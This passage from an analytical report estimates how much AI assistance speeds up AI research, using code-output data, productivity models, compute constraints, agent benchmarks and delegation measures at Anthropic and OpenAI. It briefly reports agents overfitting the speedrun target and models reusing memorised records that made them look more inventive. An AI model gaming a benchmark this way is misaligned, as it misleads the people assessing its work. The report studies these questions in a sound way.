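The eightfold figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. If the increase varies widely between people, the total gain is smaller, because each person's extra code brings diminishing returns. Suppose everyone used to write the same amount, and now one person in ten writes 62 times as much while the rest write twice as much. The average increase is still eightfold, but the square-root rule gives an average uplift of 2.06x instead of 2.83x.

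The average also covers people who do no research. Kwa notes that research would gain less if the rise came mostly from people in other jobs. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study that found managers now make twice as many code commits as before. New contributors who write little would pull the average down, so they cannot explain the rise, but they make it harder to tell whose work the average describes.

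People may also write code because they enjoy it. Kwa thinks that AI has made coding more fun and that some researchers may spend more time on it than their research justifies. This would lower the estimate because some of the extra code comes from more time spent coding, and other work gets less attention. If coding grew from 50% to 65% of researchers' time without good reason, other work would fall to 70% of its old amount. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of √(8 × 0.7), or 2.37x, in that case. Coding would have to take up three quarters of their time to lower the uplift to 2x. The loss would be greater if much of the new code were also useless. Kwa expects misplaced effort to grow as AI becomes more helpful.

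### What faster non-coding work would add

Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, so his estimates are too low if AI also helps researchers read papers, analyse results or write reports. In the Cobb-Douglas model with equal shares, speeding up other work by some factor multiplies researcher uplift by the square root of that factor. If other work became 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83x uplift would rise to 3.22x, and the 1.58x from Rush's example to about 1.8x.

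AI would have to speed up other work much more to match what Anthropic's staff believe. Their median answer in the March 2026 poll was 4x. Code output was then 5.8 times its old level, which by itself gives 2.4x. To reach 4x, AI would also have had to make all the other work about 2.8 times as fast. Anthropic says the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower than the poll suggested.

But some of the other work may have grown. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. According to Business Today, the share of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. If reviewing and supervising take time away from thinking, AI could reduce other useful work even while speeding up parts of it.

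### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic could narrow the range without a new trial by using records of how its researchers divided their time before and after AI. These records would give β directly and help estimate σ. If the split has not changed, σ is close to 1. If researchers now spend much less time on code, σ is lower. The company would have to decide whether supervising an agent counts as coding, because much of the work is now supervision.

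Separate counts for research and product teams would show whether the people who improve algorithms share in the eightfold rise. Counting pull requests as well as lines would help with the problem shown by the GitHub data. To measure wordiness, a laboratory could have an AI delete every unnecessary line from old human-written code and new AI-written code, without changing what the programs do, and compare how much each shrinks. Usefulness is harder to measure, but a laboratory could start by counting how many new programs anyone ran again after the first week.

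Some of this information already exists. METR saw lines of code and pull requests for all of Anthropic and for some research teams during its autumn 2026 review, according to the summary quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He added that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

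Experiments with a fixed task avoid counting code. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Anthropic's code output per person rose by a factor of 3.2 between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, roughly the period between those two models. If the task is mostly coding, the pilot suggests that much of the extra code did not come from faster work. If the task is representative of research, the speed-up is almost exactly the square root of 3.2, as Kwa's simplest model predicts. One pilot on one task is too little evidence to choose between these readings, but laboratories could repeat it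 with several tasks and include a group that works without AI.

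## How experiments and computing power limit the gain

Researcher uplift does not add computing power, so an uplift of 2.5x at Anthropic would not make the company's algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. The gain depends on how much researchers' extra work speeds up progress when the number of experiments they can run does not grow with it.

AI research needs experiments because nobody can reliably predict whether a new training method will help. Researchers train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Small tests need little computing power but can mislead. For example, a researcher who compared the Transformer with the LSTM only at the smallest size would have underrated the Transformer. Full-sized tests are far too expensive for most ideas. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's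 H100 chips. Writing the code faster does little to shorten such a run.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

The run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a company's research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figures come from press reports, and the others come from documents the two developers published before going public.

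| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

About 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to things other than final runs, including experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. MiniMax's share for final runs was higher, but that figure depends largely on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate roughly. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12%.

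The OpenAI total is also uncertain. It is based on investor documents from September 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter. OpenAI had also spread its research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. If it was three, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%, so the conclusion would stand. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

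More recent figures are less detailed. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, but Anthropic's IPO filing does not break that amount down further.

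Heavy spending on experiments shows that laboratories consider them worth the money, but not how much faster a laboratory would progress if its researchers sped up and its chips did not.

### From researcher uplift to a progress multiplier

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a simple rule:

speed of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

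The two exponents add up to 1 because a laboratory whose staff and experiments both became X times as fast would do everything X times as fast. The split between them is a judgement, and Greenblatt calls his view tentative. He finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order, and trusts the rule only for changes of less than about 30x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a staff working 30 times as fast would progress about 7 times as fast. This implies a labour exponent of 0.57, almost the same as Greenblatt's. The agreement is only weak support for Greenblatt's figure, because Greenblatt and Lifland have worked on the question together.

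Company budgets are a more independent check. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula like this one, a company that spends its research budget well divides it between people and compute in proportion to their exponents. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's costs for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Even if Anthropic had spent the remaining $2.9 billion entirely on researchers, compute would have taken 59% of the research budget. Labour's exponent would then be at most 0.41. But a budget reflects the value of hiring more people, while Greenblatt's rule concerns making the same people faster, which he thinks is worth much more. His exponent could therefore be higher than 0.41.

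Anthropic seems to expect less benefit from faster staff than Greenblatt does. When its staff reported a 4x gain in spring 2026, it wrote that doubling its overall pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large, or roughly 40x. Greenblatt estimates that 5.3x would be enough. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If the requirement is 40x, the labour exponent is only about 0.25. Alternatively, the staff may have greatly overstated the true uplift, which Greenblatt guessed was about 1.55x.

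With experiment compute fixed, the rule gives these multipliers:

| Researcher uplift | Where the figure comes from | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | METR's survey, lowest median | 1.11x | 1.20x | 1.27x |
| 1.55x | Greenblatt's guess | 1.14x | 1.27x | 1.36x |
| 2x | METR's survey, highest median | 1.23x | 1.46x | 1.62x |
| 2.5x | Kwa's central estimate | 1.32x | 1.66x | 1.90x |
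| 2.83x | Kwa's square-root rule | 1.37x | 1.77x | 2.07x |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff, March 2026 | 1.52x | 2.14x | 2.64x |

A multiplier of 1.5 requires an uplift of about 1.8x with an exponent of 0.7, 2.1x with Greenblatt's preferred exponent, and 3.9x with an exponent of 0.3. The highest of METR's survey medians is just below 2.1x, and Kwa's estimates for Anthropic are above it.

### How much code a multiplier of 1.5 requires

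If coding is half of the work, an uplift of 2.1x requires about 4.4 times as much useful code under the square-root rule. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, divided by METR's estimate that AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as wordy, also comes to 4.4. Taken at face value, the central estimates therefore put Anthropic's multiplier at almost exactly 1.5 in the second quarter of 2026.

The match is a coincidence, and it depends on several uncertain numbers. Putting the two rules together gives

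progress multiplier = (rise in useful code)^(β × a)

where β is coding's share of the work before AI and a is the labour exponent. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 4.4x useful code, β = 0.5, a = 0.55 | 1.50x |
| AI-assisted code is 2.57 times as long, the top of METR's interval | 1.37x |
| AI-assisted code is 1.22 times as long, the bottom of the interval | 1.68x |
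| Useful code rose only 2.5x, as in Rush's example | 1.29x |
| Coding was 30% of the work | 1.28x |
| Labour exponent of 0.3 | 1.25x |
| Labour exponent of 0.7 | 1.68x |
| AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast | 1.61x |

Errors can also add up. If coding was 30% of the work and the labour exponent is 0.3, the multiplier is only 1.14x. All the rows assume that code output rises as much for the people who improve algorithms as it does for the company on average.

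The forecast in *AI 2027* was for early 2026, when Anthropic's code output was only 5.8 times its old level. Applying the same steps to that figure gives a multiplier of 1.37.

These calculations also leave out the chips that run the AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments and compute for running AI as separate inputs to research, but a laboratory has to draw both from the same total supply. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so a chip that runs an agent for its own staff could instead serve customers. If agents took a fifth of the chips that would otherwise run experiments, progress would fall by about 10% under Greenblatt's rule, reducing a multiplier of 1.5 to 1.36. There is no public figure for the actual share.

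In practice, laboratories keep buying more compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows 3x a year. Kwa calculates from Greenblatt's rule that tripling compute every year multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year, even with no change in labour. That is more than the effect of AI assistance in the central case, but it does not count towards the progress multiplier, because the hypothetical laboratory without AI assistance would have bought the same chips.

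### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's rule assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute. A lower elasticity would cap the gain from extra labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with an elasticity of 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

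Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If laboratories responded by buying far more compute per employee, then compute can easily take the place of labour. Their first equation is

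ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. They found σ = 2.58, so when wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about 28%. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes.

But leading models grew enormously over the same period, and a test on a small model may say less about a large one. For their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted experiments by how many runs near the size of the leading model a laboratory could afford:

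E = x·K/T

T is the compute used to train the company's latest models, and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. The equation then becomes

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T + constant

This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, faster researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

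The two versions give different results because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, since model size grew faster than chips got cheaper. In the first version, laboratories bought much more computation as it got cheaper. In the second, they kept paying for near-frontier experiments even though the price rose faster than wages, which suggests that they could not do without them.

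Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. They trust the data for the first version more, but they point out that adding the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

Neither estimate is strong. Companies do not publish their research compute by year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the compute used for training runs. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI's other research runs cost about nine times as much as its final runs. Using the wrong ratio would affect the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over time.

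The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version. As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, although that number is supposed to be one of the two inputs. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the estimate of σ depends on changes in staff numbers, which include employees who do no research.

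The first version is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although at 0.89 labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes.

A wide range of elasticities gives similar answers for a speed-up of only fifty percent. The next table shows the progress multiplier with compute fixed. In every row, a 1% increase in labour initially raises progress by 0.55%.

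| Elasticity | Researchers 2.1x as fast | 4x as fast | 30x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.57x | 2.46x | 13.2x |
| 1 (Greenblatt's rule) | 1.50x | 2.14x | 6.5x |
| 0.83 | 1.48x | 2.04x | 4.9x |
| 0.5 | 1.40x | 1.70x | 2.1x |
| 0.2 | 1.20x | 1.22x | 1.22x |

Most of the argument about elasticity concerns the right-hand column, where AI does nearly all the research. At the uplifts people report today, it matters much less whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2.58. But if the elasticity is below about 0.34, a multiplier of 1.5 is impossible however fast the researchers become. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is below that threshold, although its margin of error extends above it.

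### Whether laboratories can do more with the same chips

The case for a tight limit depends on large experiments being unavoidable. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, grants that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. More chips have not allowed laboratories to run more of these experiments, because the leading models have grown too. He adds that improvements in post-training are an exception, because a laboratory can start from a model it has already trained.

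Researchers can save compute by learning more from small tests. If AI helped them get the same information from runs half as large, they could do twice as many, which by Greenblatt's rule would make progress 1.37 times as fast even if nobody worked any faster. How far researchers can trust small tests probably depends on the idea, since some changes help only at large scale.

Laboratories can also waste less of the compute they have. Denain and Wu write that chips do less work during experiments than during final runs, partly because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. An AI agent that finds a bug before a run starts, or restarts a failed job at night, recovers some of the lost time. AI can also make the training code faster, though the published gains are modest so far. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut a language model's training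 time by 1%.

Better algorithms can let a laboratory do more with the same budget, since, as Forethought observes, they have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Whitfill and Wu object that the same algorithms also make the largest model a laboratory can train more powerful, so the number of experiments it can run near that size stays the same. Who is right depends on what the laboratory wants to learn. Better algorithms let it run more tests if it is looking for cheaper ways to reach last year's level of capability, but they help much less if it needs to know what will work in its next and largest run.

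These savings could make a fifty percent speed-up easier to reach. With a researcher uplift of 1.7x and 30% more useful experiments from the same chips, Greenblatt's rule gives a speed-up of almost exactly 1.5x. But researchers who have more time already spend some of it reducing the computing power their experiments need, and the 0.55 exponent presumably accounts for that. Only savings beyond what faster researchers would achieve anyway should count separately.

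Choosing better experiments might save the most compute, since many experiments test ideas that nobody ends up using. That choice takes judgement, and in April 2026 Anthropic said that its gains from AI were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted by Kwa). Newer models may have better research judgement, but an increase in the amount of code written would not show whether they do.

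In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory with the same total compute as today's companies but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects it to make much less progress than today's companies should also expect a laboratory with a very large number of automated researchers to make much more.

The comparison shows that labour matters at today's level of compute, but speeding researchers up need not affect progress as much as slowing them down. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting point as in the last table, progress would be about six times slower if researchers became ten times slower, but only twice as fast if they became ten times faster.

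Theory is unlikely to settle how far compute limits the gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical model published in October 2026, says that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves the resulting limit for later work. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials instead. A laboratory could randomly assign different amounts of compute to similar research teams and count how many of their improvements still work in a larger model. If it also varied how much AI help each team had, it could see whether faster researchers gain less when chips are scarce. Testing the improvements in a larger model would use a lot of compute, so only a few companies could run such a trial at the scale that matters.

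## What AI systems achieve as researchers

The estimates so far treat AI as a tool that makes human researchers faster, mainly at writing code. If AI systems can also do part of the research themselves, by choosing experiments, running them and drawing conclusions, the gain could be larger. But these systems would still have to share the same chips with human researchers.

AI systems do research better when the goal is clearly defined. The best systems can already beat people when a program scores every attempt. On open questions, they can manage the engineering but do much of the remaining research badly.

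### Improving a score that someone else has set

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by about 3x on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52x on average in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

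Speed-ups multiply, so Claude's 52x and a researcher's 4x should be compared by their logarithms. On that scale, Claude's speed-up is 2.9 times the researcher's, rather than 13 times. A person who kept up the same pace would reach 52x in about 11 to 23 hours. Most people would slow down as they ran out of improvements, so it would probably take longer.

Anthropic also warns that 52x is not a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Even a real improvement to one component can have a small effect on the whole. For example, AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Google's code 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%, so that piece must have taken up about 5% of training time.

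A project Anthropic published in April 2026 was closer to real research. The question was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

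### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) tested agents on heavily optimized code from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, and METR estimates that they spent around 1,650 hours doing so.

Early progress cost only about $200 of labour per 1% improvement, because contributors mostly used techniques others had invented. Since early 2025, each 1% has taken about 16 hours of labour, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR based this figure on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

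METR used the cost of human work to define an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Suppose an agent makes the code 1% faster for $1,000 and then gets stuck. A person who needs $2,500 for each 1% would match it after spending $2,500, which is therefore the agent's horizon. The agent is better value than the person only on budgets below that.

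Six models each worked alone with up to five days and $10,000, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran their code again, so they were noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making the code about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made it 4% faster.

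The best agent's horizon of $3,300 equals about 22 hours of human work. Contributors cut the contest's training time by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, so a 1.5% gain equals about a week of usual progress. METR concludes that agents working alone have had minimal effect on that progress.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but rejected changes that fitted the exact target too closely, such as stopping training as soon as the error reached the required level. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would help less with other models.

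The horizons depend strongly on what human progress costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the cost of the human work, because it left out background thinking and the published research that contributors drew on. The comparison also disadvantages the agents because their costs include chips, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the human figure covers only labour. Correcting either problem would make the agents look more cost-effective, but the best of them would still have improved the code by only 1.5%.

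METR also had to discard an earlier set of runs that started from a November 2024 record. The models remembered some later records and reused them, which made them look more inventive than they were. METR found no sign of this in the runs it kept, but it can't rule out that the companies had trained their models on the speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results underwhelming but says the newest models could do better.

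### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why an agent can lead at first and then fall behind. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach every apple. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

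Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low branches, where both pick, and the second covers the high branches, where only the human picks.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as the human for the same money. If the human's rate is 0.1 per $1,000, the shares of apples picked are:

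| Total spending | Human alone | Agent alone | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 26% | 27% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 30% | 46% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 30% | 67% |

The human overtakes the agent at a budget of about $3,400, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. The best plan is to spend the first $1,350 on the agent and the rest on the human. Compared with hiring only the human, this adds the equivalent of about $1,160 of human work, whether the total budget is $5,000 or $50,000. Running the agent a second time would add almost nothing.

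In this model, an agent gives a one-time jump, but a progress multiplier of 1.5 needs an extra half-year of progress every year. Agents working alone could provide that only if new models kept finding improvements that earlier models could not. Cunningham and Shetty estimate the jump, as of March 2026, at about a week of one professional's work in one passage and around a month in another. Suppose better models arrive six times a year, and each brings a full jump on a problem that one person works on full-time. Progress on that problem would be about 12% faster if each jump were worth a week, and 50% faster if each were worth a month. If ten people worked on the problem, jumps worth a month of one person's work would make progress only 5% faster.

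Agents should therefore help most with problems that few people have worked on. The 52x result fits this pattern, because a gain that large is possible only if the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic used the same test each time, so the rise from 3x to 52x is good evidence that the models became much better at this kind of work in a year, but it doesn't show how much they could improve a laboratory's main training code, which skilled people have already worked on for years. The speedrun, where the best gain was 1.5%, is probably a better guide to that. Anthropic's supervision project was a newer problem, which may partly explain why the agents did so well. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the two researchers' week would have cost about $12,000 in labour, so the agents closed four times as much of the gap as the researchers did, at 1.5 times the cost.

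Some evidence suggests that agents can find worthwhile improvements in code that an expert has tuned. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent work for two days on his own code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy said the gains were real but not groundbreaking. Many came from adjusting numerical settings, and one kind came from only changing the random seed.

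Human contributors to the speedrun have found deeper improvements. One of them, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21% in October 2024, and companies have since used it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out the help that agents give people in finding ideas like this. It also assumes that human discoveries never create further improvements for agents to make, although in practice a new method usually needs a lot of tuning that agents could do.

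### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested the research judgement of Claude models using its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a direction that led the work off course. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

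Anthropic deliberately chose moments for this test when researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that a model has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% figures both applied to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to go wrong in over two thirds of their decisions for its suggestions to be better more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, though it relies on a Claude model to judge other Claude models. A model with worse judgement than a researcher can still give useful advice if the researcher can recognise its good suggestions.

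In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgement over a whole research project. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, chips for experiments and full access to the web. One or two of the researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

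The human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. The human authors praised the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents did better than the project's collaborators had expected, since nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

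The agents failed at interpreting their results. They dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then reported the negative results as findings. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both used less than half of their model budget. Another copy of the model reviewed the drafts, repeatedly rejected them, and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims.

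Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers. No human tried to answer the same questions in six days, so the test doesn't show that agents are worse than people given equal time. But lack of time doesn't explain why the agents gave up on ideas early and left money unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

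### How much research the laboratories delegate

Anthropic and OpenAI also measure how much of their research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI use) to AL5 (full automation). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request while a human supervises.

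In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The low February figure fits METR's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model then, could not do research and development in key domains.

Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. The index also measures delegation rather than speed. If the 26% took no human time, Amdahl's law would give a total speedup of 1/0.74, or roughly 1.35x. The real gain must be smaller, because supervision takes time and some of the work might not have been worth doing without AI. Much of the work is probably coding, so multiplying 1.35x by the earlier estimates of researcher uplift would count the same gain twice.

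OpenAI says that by its own measurements it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But humans still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

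OpenAI's agents are doing more work. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the company's researchers used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday in mid-August. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. But these figures measure how long agents work, not what they achieve. An agent in the NeurIPS test could work for most of a week and still produce a paper that the graders rejected.

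### Where judgement still limits the gain

As of late 2026, AI is good at research tasks with quick, reliable feedback. It can find out why a training job crashes, tune settings, reproduce a known method and run a well-specified experiment. People still make most decisions about which questions to pursue and when to approve an expensive training run. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies have handed over decision-making to AI less than any other part of research. They also quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions are waiting for human input around 80% of the time.

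Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without good judgement, because setting the direction takes up only a few percent of the work. If people had to do just 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of up to 20x. But Kirgis and colleagues saw failures throughout the whole project. The agents needed judgement to decide whether a test was strong enough, whether a criticism was serious and whether to start again. A person checking all those decisions would do far more than 5% of the work.

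How much judgement AI research needs also depends on where better algorithms come from. Anthropic says most progress is incremental, made as researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Today's agents are well suited to that, and to repeatedly filtering data, training a model and checking the score, which has produced many past gains. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and neither came from adjusting settings. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the leading laboratories is open-ended research and how much is improving a fixed score.

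Some of the most important work is also expensive to test. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find it easier to improve the prompts and tools around a finished model, where a test costs little, than to improve the main stage of training. Small tests of that stage can mislead and full-size ones can cost millions of dollars, so an agent can't try 700 changes in two days, and someone has to judge which few justify the computing power.

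## Whether AI progress has sped up so far

If AI assistance makes research faster, models should improve faster than they otherwise would. Nobody can observe how fast they would have improved without it, but researchers can check whether models improve faster now than a few years ago. Most public measures show a speed-up in 2024, before AI could do much of the research, and a steady pace since then. Anthropic's internal data show a second speed-up from late 2025, and METR attributes most of it to AI.

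### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the speedup to April 2024 and estimated the pace after that at about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before.

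Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves for AI progress by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later data. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

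Several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power for running models. AI assistance is unlikely to have caused them, since AI tools still slowed experienced programmers down in METR's trial in early 2025.

Whether the pace rose again once agents became useful matters more for the progress multiplier, and Epoch AI's table suggests it did not. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning model to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model beat Fable 5 until September, when Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. That makes the pace since GPT-5 about 16 points a year, and Astra is less than two points above the trend line.

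These figures could still hide a large change in the multiplier. Ho and colleagues (2025) attributed a little over half of the rise in capability to algorithms and data. By that estimate, if the multiplier rose from 1.1 before GPT-5 to 1.5 after it and nothing else changed, the pace would rise from 14.8 to about 17.7 points a year, adding 2.4 points by the time of Fable 5. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 alone extends about three points on each side.

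### Time horizons

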